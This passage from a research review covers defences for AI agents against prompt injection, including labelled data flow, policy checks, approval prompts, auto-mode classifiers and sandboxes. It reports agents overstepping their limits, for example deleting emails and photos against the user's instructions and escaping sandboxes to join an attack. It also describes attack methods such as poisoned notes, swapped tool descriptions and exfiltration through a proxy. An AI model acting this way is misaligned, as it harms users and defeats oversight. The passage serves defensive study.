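Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the usual rules for combining labels. If a value $z$ derives from $x$ and $y$, it counts as trusted only if both of them do, and its permitted readers are the people allowed to read both:

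$$\text{readers}(z) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

If Ana, Ben and Cal may read one file, and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both files.

### An address from the meeting notes

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, discusses a Google DeepMind example in which a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, saying that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. Suppose an attacker has edited those notes.

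The planning model writes a program that fetches the notes, extracts the name and the address, fetches the document and sends it. The planning model never reads the notes, so the attacker can't add a step. But the second model reads them to extract the details, and the planted text leads it to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. That address is valid, so it passes the format check.

With only the dual-LLM pattern, the document would now go to the attacker. Willison, who designed the pattern, had not noticed this flaw. In CaMeL, the address carries a label recording that it came from the notes. If the policy allows email only to addresses that the user typed or already trusts, the interpreter refuses the call or asks the user, even if nobody has recognised the planted text as an attack.

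The same rule would stop the email if the notes were genuine but Bob's address was new to the system. An attacker could still have the wrong document sent to Bob by changing the document name in the notes and leaving his address alone, provided the policy lets Bob read that document.

### CaMeL's guarantee and its price

In systems like CaMeL, a tool call that violates its policy doesn't run unless a person approves it. According to Kolluri and colleagues, if the labels and policies are correct, untrusted data cannot influence consequential actions. This holds even for attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which can't be inferred from a low attack success rate in a test.

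Agents complete fewer tasks under these rules. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such defences lowered task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30% compared with undefended agents. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67% for CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, measured only 30% (29 of 97 tasks) with an adapted version of CaMeL. None of its 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded.

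Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured how much of CaMeL's loss in task completion comes from its policy checks. They ran CaMeL with two models on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. Turning the checks on reduced task completion from 67% to 37.5% with one model and from 71% to 37.5% with the other. The version without checks still had separate planning and reading models, so it was not an undefended agent.

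The checks had only a small measured benefit to set against that drawback. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs without them and in none of 588 with them. One reason for the small difference is that about two-thirds of the attacks needed a tool call that the user's task would never include, and a fixed plan generally stops those without any labels. AgentDojo's attack texts are also fixed, whereas an adaptive attacker would concentrate on the values that flow through the plan, such as the address in the meeting notes, where only the checks help.

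CaMeL works least well on tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. A user may ask it to carry out the to-do list in an email, but the planning model has to write the program without seeing the list. In one of Garby and colleagues' runs without policy checks, the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named, so the attacker who controlled the file could choose the tool.

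Planning ahead is even harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for these agents averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo, because each plan has to cover whatever might appear on the screen.

Each untrusted document can also require another model call, and someone has to write and maintain a policy for every tool. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, warn that organisations with hundreds of tools could end up with inconsistent rules.

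### Labels that save approvals

Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, object to the usual way of comparing defended agents with undefended ones. In that comparison, a blocked call counts as a failure for the defended agent, while the undefended agent acts without asking anyone. Real products often ask the user before consequential actions, so the researchers counted how many approvals each design needed.

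*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that is more flexible than CaMeL. FIDES hides a tool result from the planning model only if showing it would change the label of the whole conversation. The model can still choose to open a hidden result. If it opens an untrusted one, the conversation also counts as untrusted, and consequential calls then need approval.

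On AgentDojo, an ordinary agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed. Adding labels reduced this to 32, and FIDES needed 19. The researchers' agent, Prudentia, also shows the model the labels and policies so it can plan around them. It completed 59% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for the ordinary agent.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which means marking it as trusted. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each task. But if the email contains a planted instruction, endorsing it by mistake lets the agent follow that instruction without asking for approval. The experiments assumed that a person would stop malicious calls, so they don't show how often users would mistakenly endorse such an email.

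### Progent's rules for each tool

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a list of permitted tool calls based on the user's request, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. The rules cover which tool the agent calls and with which arguments, but not where the arguments came from.

In their example, a user asks an agent to do the jobs in an email from Alice. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the model proposes new rules that allow reading mail and posting there. Progent then uses a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, to compare the two policies. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only when

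$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

The new policy allows more than the old one, so it needs approval. Later the agent learns the user's Slack name, and the policy narrows to allow Slack messages only to that name. This change needs no approval. Another email then contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox. The agent can't follow it because no rule allows the agent to send email, and adding one would need approval.

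Progent can therefore attempt tasks whose steps aren't known in advance. On AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. But Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the 1.0% reflects how well a model wrote the policies rather than the effect of the approval rule. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

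*SecureClaw* measured a higher attack success rate for Progent, 3.8%, but Progent completed 61% of tasks in that comparison, twice as many as CaMeL. The SecureClaw system also completed 61% and let through 0.6% of attacks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) cautions that hand-written Progent policies are error-prone and that planted text might cause an update to loosen them. Refusing every update that loosens a policy would remove the second risk, but the agent could then never do the jobs in Alice's email.

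Attacks that use only permitted calls remain possible. For example, a rule can control who receives a Slack message, but the message can still be false. Shi and colleagues also leave out attacks that persuade an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models and recommend building agents for narrower jobs. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger a consequential action. They describe six ways to approach this. The tasks in the last column follow from each restriction.

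| Pattern | What it forbids | What planted text can still do | A task it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Showing the model the results of its actions | Nothing through those results | Answering a question from a web page |
| Plan, then execute | Changing the list of tool calls after reading | Alter the contents of a planned email | Doing the jobs listed in an email |
| Map-reduce | Passing on more than a restricted answer about each document, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified | Combining free-text notes on several documents |
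| Dual LLM | Showing untrusted text to the model that has tools | Change an extracted value, such as an address | Choosing the next tool from an error message |
| Code, then execute | Rewriting the program after reading | Change the data the program handles | Open-ended debugging |
| Context minimisation | Keeping the user's request in context when the model writes its reply | Distort the reply from within retrieved data | A reply that depends on the user's exact wording |

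CaMeL is an example of "code, then execute", with labels added to protect the data. Unlike the rest, context minimisation protects against instructions in the user's own message, such as a customer's attempt to talk a sales chatbot into a large discount.

The patterns work best for small jobs. A customer-service bot that only sends people to the right settings page loses little by never reading the results of its actions. For a software engineering agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list only the dual-LLM pattern. A programmer would notice the restriction, since much of the work is reading an error and deciding what to try next.

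### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, applies to whole sessions, so it needs no labels on individual values. It names three properties:

- The agent processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent may have at most two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but it also covers harm that doesn't require data to leave, such as deleting a database.

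Meta gives three ways for an email assistant to comply with its rule. The assistant could read only mail from trusted senders, work without access to sensitive data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Without human approval, it can't read strangers' mail, search the user's private mailbox and reply to any address. Meta concedes that the rule fits background jobs like this badly, because asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

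Cline's issue-reading agent seems to have had all three properties, so the rule would have required supervision. Cline later barred such agents from running commands, which removed one of the three.

Meta says the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or less serious results of injection, such as misinformation in an answer.

### Products and newer designs

Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that each piece of content carries a trust label and a privacy label, which pass automatically through tool calls.

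GitHub offers a blunter control for agents that run in its workflows, which lets a project set a minimum trust level for content. The trust level of each item depends on its author's relationship to the project and on whether the project has merged it. Software outside the model removes anything below the minimum before it reaches the model. This could have kept the planted issue title away from Cline's agent, but that agent's whole job was to read outsiders' issues.

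Researchers are trying to recover some of the lost usefulness with newer designs. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as requiring the security team's approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If a program breaks a rule, the planning model gets an explanation and can try again.

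*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents TACIT, which uses a programming language's type system to limit where data can go and lets a single model both read and act. TACIT completed roughly as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL and blocked every attack but one. In that one, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a planted review recommending another, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack.

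Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, about as many as CaMeL did with its checks turned off. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Randori first tests its program on artificial data, so it can correct the program before handling untrusted data. The program can also mark certain data as trusted in advance, such as the contents of a bill that the user has asked it to pay.

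### When the labels or the policy are wrong

These systems, which their makers describe as secure by design, are protected only as far as their labels and policies reach. Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks data. Suppose a program changes a marker only when an account balance is low. If the balance is high, CaMeL leaves the marker labelled public, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. Such a gap is harder to exploit because the attacker doesn't write the program. Garby and colleagues built Randori in a language for which they have a computer-checked proof that this kind of leak can't occur.

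No proof can show that a source is labelled correctly. Chang and colleagues point out that an attacker can evade restrictions on untrusted sources by compromising a trusted one or by getting a rule into the agent's memory. Kolluri and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so their defence would not cover the attack on Cursor. It would also treat strangers' messages as trusted if they carried the user's label, as in OpenClaw's group chats.

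Labels can also be too coarse. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes it as an open problem to choose which parts of a model's context should have separate labels. Using one label for an entire conversation is simple, but one email from a stranger then makes the whole conversation untrusted.

The policies also depend on people. *SPA* (2026) notes that detailed rules for each tool can express more than a uniform rule, but the guarantee then depends on every rule being correct and complete. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any defence that requires users to think about security policies. Users who face constant requests may start approving everything, and the system would then carry out any bad exception they approved.

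Even when labels and policies are correct, an agent allowed to summarise a web page can repeat false claims from it. Tallam and Miller note that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final answer, so a planted request could reach the user in a summary and persuade them to act on it.

### Why defenders accept the lost tasks

Supporters don't claim that these designs stop every attack. Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is a failure in security, because attackers keep looking for the remaining 1%. Microsoft advises designers to assume that an attacker or a model's mistake could trigger any action that a user's prompt could. With a fixed rule, designers at least know in advance which actions remain possible and can decide whether the worst of them is acceptable. They can't do this with a model that usually resists attacks, because nobody knows which wording will work next.

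This reply is convincing for payments and software releases, where one bad action can do more harm than many refused ones. It is weaker for everyday work, because people may switch the checks off if their agent can't do half its tasks.

Randori's two failures, both examples of bounded failure, came from the same test. The user asked the agent to pay a bill as a file instructed, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. The program had endorsed the file, so the payment passed the checks. Without endorsement, Randori blocks the attack, but it also can't pay a genuine bill from a file. Garby and colleagues tested this stricter setting on two models. Task completion fell from 75% to 62.5% on one and from 65% to 54% on the other.

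## How sandboxes and approvals have held up

Randori's program decided in advance which files to trust, but most agents in use ask their users to approve such exceptions. This works extremely well when the approver makes no mistakes, but real users approve many of the dangerous calls that researchers show them.

### Defences in the rebuilt incidents

Wang and colleagues reran 62 of their 108 rebuilt versions with defences taken from the original incident report or the vendor's fix. For 25 of these, they also wrote an adaptive variant, which tries to cause the same harm in a form the defence might miss. The table adds up the sessions of all five models.

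| Defence | Sessions with harm | With an adaptive variant |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated user confirms actions | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Software tracks where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Software checks tool calls, for example against a list of allowed addresses or a spending cap | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| The model gets extra instructions or labels, or another model monitors it | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |

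Without defences, the models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions. The rows cover different incidents, so small differences between them mean little, but the jump from 4% to 28% is large enough to matter. The checks that failed mostly matched the form of an action. One scanned outgoing messages for account balances, but not their attachments. Another blocked the use of saved passwords on sites the user hadn't named, but didn't stop the agent from using a session that was already open.

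An approval can have the same weakness. In 2025 Check Point Research reported that a tool in Cursor could change after the user had approved it. When Wang and colleagues reproduced this flaw with approval tied to the tool's name, harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions. When they tied approval to a hash of the tool's description (a short code that changes whenever the text does) and checked it at every call, harm occurred in none of 16 sessions.

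The simulated user's perfect record shows only how much harm approval could prevent if the person approving never made a mistake. This user approved only what the task required and never got tired, and no attacker tried to mislead it. The 135 sessions also come from only about nine rebuilt incidents, each run three times by each of the five models.

Four of the five models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without. The exception was GPT-5.6 Luna, which completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence.

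Real users often face a harder decision. In the rebuilt Replit incident, the agent destroyed the live data by running the project's tests, which used the production database. A user who asked for a bug fix would expect the agent to run the tests, and an approval prompt with the test command would not show which database the tests used.

### How often people catch a dangerous request

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands. These rates don't measure the share of dangerous requests that people approve, which is the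 number that matters for security.

Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands in approval prompts. It paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. None of the testers' own files were at risk, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic published the result to support replacing approval prompts with an automated check.

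One of the main arguments for sandboxing is that people will read prompts more carefully if they see fewer of them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The fall from 17% to 5% suggests that fewer prompts probably do help, but about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. A sandbox that only reduces the number of prompts would leave most of that problem in place.

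People were more alert in an experiment by Yan. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Seven of the actions overreached, meaning the agent did more than it should have. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the overreaching ones (96 of 238). In another group, which had an automated reviewer, every overreaching action still reached a person, judging by the numbers, and people approved 46% of them.

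A third group wrote rules in advance and saw only the actions that those rules referred to them. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, though this figure isn't directly comparable with the other groups' because the rules determined which actions came up. Among the first 94 participants, this group also did worse overall, blocking 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on every action. This is a problem for systems that rely on users to write good permission policies.

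Yan's participants probably did better than Anthropic's testers because they had only 18 decisions to make and their only task was supervision. Developers at work are more like the testers, because they have code to finish and approval prompts interrupt them.

Developers also admit to approving actions without close review. Of the 203 coding-agent users surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% said they often did so for at least one of seven types of action. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The type they most often approved this way was access to the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%). This is a problem for sandboxes, because whether to allow a new network address is one of the main decisions a sandbox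 leaves to the user.

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents often gave approval without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after they adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. They recruited through social media and a paid survey site, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general, and a survey can't show what caused the difference.

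Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely people checked an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was and how much time they had. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. But products commonly treat approval as lasting by offering a button that stops further requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had either clicked that button for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

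Approval prompts might work better if they explained what a command would do. Wang and colleagues tested a similar idea on models, using recreated incidents in which each model had repeatedly caused harm. Harm occurred in 85% to 98% of these sessions. Adding a note after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, such as that the tests would wipe the production database, reduced this to one in 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other models. A neutral note of the same length made almost no difference. Nobody has shown that people would respond as well to such warnings, and whoever writes them must already know about the hazard.

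### Letting a model approve

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a model approves or blocks each risky action. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version made it the default on every plan.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which the agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check. A classifier, itself a language model, checks most other actions against what the user asked for. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. This keeps text planted in the results from reaching the classifier directly, and keeps the agent's explanations from influencing its decision. A separate detector scans tool results and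 warns the agent if they seem to contain planted instructions.

If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decisions go back to the user.

The classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. How many dangerous actions it misses depends heavily on which ones the testers choose:

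| Actions tested | Number | Missed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% | Anthropic |
| Artificial attempts to send out private data | 1,000 | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| The dangerous commands from the tester study | 1,053 | 11% | Anthropic |
| Ambiguous requests in running software systems | 128 | 81% | Machine Heart |

The 17% corresponds to nine misses, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

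Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much higher figure from an outside test, partly because the test concentrated on unclear cases like these. Many of the risky changes also never reached the classifier, because the agent made them by editing files in the project folder. On some projects, such files control live systems.

In the tester study, auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. In Anthropic's comparison of real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, a grading model found serious harm the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

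Auto mode is probably safer than relying on a person who has stopped reading the approval prompts. Anthropic doesn't claim that it is safer than an attentive reviewer, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

There is less evidence on how well automated approval stops injection. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without it, so the difference is too small to show much about auto mode's effect. The effect was clearer for OpenAI's equivalent, in which a second agent reviews requests. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with automatic review. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older Claude model,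 and attacks designed to get past the reviewer might succeed more often.

Apollo Research, an outside firm, targeted auto mode's classifier with artificial attacks inserted into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed.

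Anthropic has also published a few cases in which auto mode prevented harm. Companies rarely publish such cases. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to post it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the upload, and Claude asked the user what to do.

When the classifier misses something, the action runs with whatever access the session has. Auto mode therefore doesn't replace a sandbox, which Claude Code leaves off by default.

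### Boundaries that broke

Sandboxes and approval systems contain bugs like any other software. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code to Anthropic. Three of them let code from a hostile project run before the user had agreed to anything, because Claude Code read the project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer.

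Cowork's limit on network access failed when a researcher got data out through Anthropic's own service. Anthropic fixed this by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests made with the session's own token, so the agent can no longer use that service to upload files to a stranger's account.

Anthropic says that the widely used components in its products, including the hypervisor and gVisor, have been dependable, and that the part that failed was a proxy it wrote itself. That is one company's experience, but it makes sense, because other people have attacked and repaired the widely used components for years, while a new proxy has had far less testing.

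Companies have also begun to test whether an agent can escape its sandbox on its own. Wang and colleagues report that the AI search company Perplexity had agents running on a dozen models try to break out of its sandbox, and some of the agents got around its limits on network access. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's hacking evaluations got out of their sandboxes, and hundreds of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

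### What the review of 100 agents measured

A widely reported statistic from June 2026, that only 11% of production agents pass a security bar, suggests that very few have adequate defences. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) attributed it to a new independent assessment. The headline of Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) said that only 11% survive a single hostile document.

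*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (AIRQ; Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) bases this figure on a review of public documentation, without giving the agents any hostile documents. Adversa AI, which leads the project, is a security company specialising in AI agents and so has a commercial interest in the subject, although contributors from other organisations took part.

According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, a set of AI programs collects vendors' documentation, vulnerability records and published research on each agent. It then scores the agent's default configuration on how exposed it is to attack, how much damage it could do and how good its defences are. People review the results that the programs flag and approve the final list.

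The 11% are agents that score at least 5 out of 10 for exposure and at least 7 out of 15 for defence. Another 33% score at least 7 for defence but below 5 for exposure, so 44% of the agents have adequate defences by the review's standard. Removing a risky feature could even move an agent out of the 11%, by lowering its exposure score.

The defence score also depends on what a vendor has made public. Each of five types of defence can earn up to three points, but a control described only in the vendor's documentation can earn at most two, and a control that reviewers have to infer from the product's design can earn at most one. Some agents may therefore score badly because their defences are secret. The rule is reasonable for a buyer deciding what to trust, but it makes the score a poor estimate of how often an attack would succeed. Neelou and colleagues also say that sandboxing cuts the remaining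 risk by a factor of about 2.6, a figure they got by comparing their own scores rather than counting incidents.

The review is more useful as a survey of default settings. It found that the controls that would contain an agent are often off, optional or available only on a paid plan. Claude Code's sandbox fits this pattern. As a result, many users have less protection than their product could give them.

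### Absent, broken or permitted

There are three possible explanations when an agent does harm: its sandbox was missing or switched off, the sandbox's boundary broke, or the sandbox allowed the harmful action.

Wang and colleagues' catalogue includes an incident in which an OpenClaw assistant deleted more than 200 emails after its user had told it only to suggest which ones to delete. When the conversation grew long, the assistant shortened its record of it and lost that instruction. The user had in effect asked for an approval step, but it existed only as text in the model's context. A mail tool that couldn't delete anything would have prevented the loss.

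A user asked Claude Cowork to organise a desktop, and it deleted a folder of photographs. The sandbox allowed this because Cowork's virtual machine limits which folders the agent's code can reach, and tidying a folder requires access to it. Wang and colleagues rebuilt a related case in which some files were only placeholders for documents stored online. The agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. Codex and Claude Code, both running without approval prompts, made this mistake in all three of their runs. Cowork's option to forbid deletions would prevent this, but it would also leave the old copies in place.

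Permitted network access can cause harm in the same way. In another incident, coding agents published internal screenshots in public GitHub projects under employees' accounts. A proxy that lets developers use GitHub would normally have allowed this too.

Broken boundaries are probably the least common of the three in the public record. Of the 72 incidents with harm outside tests and demonstrations, 44 involved a wrong target or unchecked authority, where an agent typically misused access it already had. Wang and colleagues classify the harm in only ten of the 72 as a containment breach, and in some of those the agent may have gone beyond its task without defeating any technical limit.

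Incident reports don't show whether agents more often cause harm because they have no sandbox or because the sandbox allows the harmful action. The reports rarely record what an agent had access to or whether a sandbox was on. The agents' owners may not know either, since only 20% of developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Cases in which a sandbox worked are seldom reported.

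Replit's agent held credentials for the production database, so a sandbox on its commands would have helped only if it had also blocked the connection to that database. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping production credentials in an account the agent can't use, and having a person approve destructive commands and payments. The tester study is a reason to rely more on separate credentials, because they protect the data even if nobody reads the approval prompt.

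## Whether incident rates will stay low

Prompt injection has few confirmed victims so far, but personal agents that read email and spend money reached millions of people only in autumn 2026. Whether harm stays low depends partly on the measure. Someone deciding whether to use an agent would want to know the harm per agent. A developer comparing two versions of a product would look at harm per task, and a bank or regulator would look at total harm. As use grows, one measure can fall while another rises.

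### A model with four factors

Suppose that $N$ agents are in use for a year and each reads $h$ hostile items on average. An agent obeys a hostile item with probability $o$, and obeying does damage with probability $d$. The expected number of harmful incidents is

$$H = N \cdot h \cdot o \cdot d$$

The first two factors make up exposure, the $E$ in the earlier formula for registry counts. The last two make up $p$, the chance that an encounter ends in harm. No public data cover all four, so the figures here are invented. With 10 million agents, one hostile item each, a 0.1% chance of obeying and a 10% chance of damage, there would be 1,000 incidents a year:

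$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 1 \times 0.001 \times 0.1 = 1{,}000$$

Suppose exposure grows tenfold while developers cut the chance that an agent obeys an injected instruction by three-quarters. The total rises to 2,500, but the other two rates depend on why exposure grew. The table assumes that each agent starts with 1,000 tasks a year.

| | Start | Ten times as many agents | Ten times as many tasks per agent | Ten times as much planted text |
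|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total incidents | 1,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Incidents per agent | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Incidents per task | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 4 million |

If people run more agents, total incidents could more than double even while a vendor truthfully reports that its product is four times as safe. If attackers plant more text for agents to read, all three rates get worse. To keep the total at 1,000 incidents, developers would have to make agents a tenth as likely to obey planted text.

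The factors also affect one another. As more people use agents, attackers have more reason to plant text, so $h$ may grow with $N$. Giving agents access to bank accounts raises $d$. Like the registries, the model counts every incident equally, whatever its scale.

The same arithmetic applies to accidents, but they need no attacker, so criminals' preferences can't keep their number low. Growth in use should therefore increase accidents more directly than it increases injections.

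### Millions of new personal agents

Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on 8 September 2026. Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that, a few weeks after the launch, more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that about a quarter of the people who had created a Muse used it daily, according to Сизов's *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (2026).

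For this one product, $N$ could be about 2.5 million or 10 million, depending on what counts as an agent in use. The lower figure may undercount the agents in use, because Muse can work in the background and could read a hostile email on a day when its owner doesn't open the app. OpenAI's dots are also always on, and CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings and arranging travel among their uses.

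Many people have given Muse the kind of access that makes $d$ large. Connecting it to email or a calendar is popular, according to Сизов, and more than a quarter of active users who shopped through it spent over $200 per purchase on average. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that demand was so high that Zuckerberg had to get the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits. Meta has a reason to encourage more shopping because it plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale.

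Payments have some protection that email lacks. Banks look for fraud and can often reverse a charge, whereas nobody can take back a leaked message. But these protections work best when someone notices the charge, and the scam site that Zscaler found asked agents for only $3, which a cardholder might overlook.

Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was building the computing capacity to serve more than a billion people within a few years, about a hundred times as many as had accounts in October. If the number of users grew that much, the product of $o$ and $d$ would have to fall by 99% to keep the total from rising, even if each agent met no more hostile text than before. That growth is Meta's ambition, and Muse might instead lose its users as quickly as it gained them. Still, a safety improvement that looks impressive in a test could easily be too small to offset such growth.

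### Cheaper attacks and longer memories

People who want to attack agents no longer need to write the injected instructions themselves. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing such instructions. The tools are advertised on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Proofpoint sells email security and so has an interest in the threat, but it calls the techniques experimental and questions whether agents would process the text in one technique as intended.

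An advertisement shows only that someone hopes to sell a tool, which may work so poorly that its buyers lose money. But even a bad tool can raise $h$, because it lets unskilled people make many attempts.

In its April 2026 report, Google gave two reasons to expect injection to grow in scale and sophistication. Injection used to bring attackers little benefit for the effort, because it was considered exotic and difficult, and a hijacked system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. Agents are now capable enough to be worth hijacking, and attackers have begun to automate their own work with agents, which reduces the effort. This reasoning seems sound and is a better reason to expect growth than the 32% rise that Google measured, but it doesn't indicate how large the growth will be.

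Persistent memory could make each successful injection more damaging. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can go on acting on corrupt information long after the original source is gone, and that the information can spread to other agents. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a planted rule has a 1% chance of causing harm in any one task. If it stays in memory for 50 tasks, the chance that it causes harm at least once is

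$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

According to Constantin, poisoned memory was also one of four ways that research teams broke agents in demonstrations within ten days in July 2026. A stored rule has a drawback for the attacker, because a vendor can search for it and delete it across all its users' accounts.

### Why most criminals still target people

Proofpoint found that criminals were attacking AI systems less than many security leaders had expected. It speculates that criminals have little reason to change because deceiving people still works very well. It expects more of them to try as the number of AI applications worth attacking grows.

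A rough calculation shows how much incident rates could depend on the adoption of agents. Suppose a criminal rents a tool for $150 and emails 100,000 people. Each agent that reads the email has a 0.1% chance of obeying the instructions in it, an agent that obeys does damage 10% of the time, and each success earns the criminal $200. The expected income is $20 if 1% of recipients have an agent that reads the email and $400 if 20% do, and the criminal breaks even at 7.5%.

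These figures are invented, except for the price of the tool, but they illustrate why attacks might not grow in proportion to use. Criminals could ignore agents for years and then start attacking them within months, once enough people had one. The low number of victims when few people had personal agents is therefore weak evidence about what will happen when many do.

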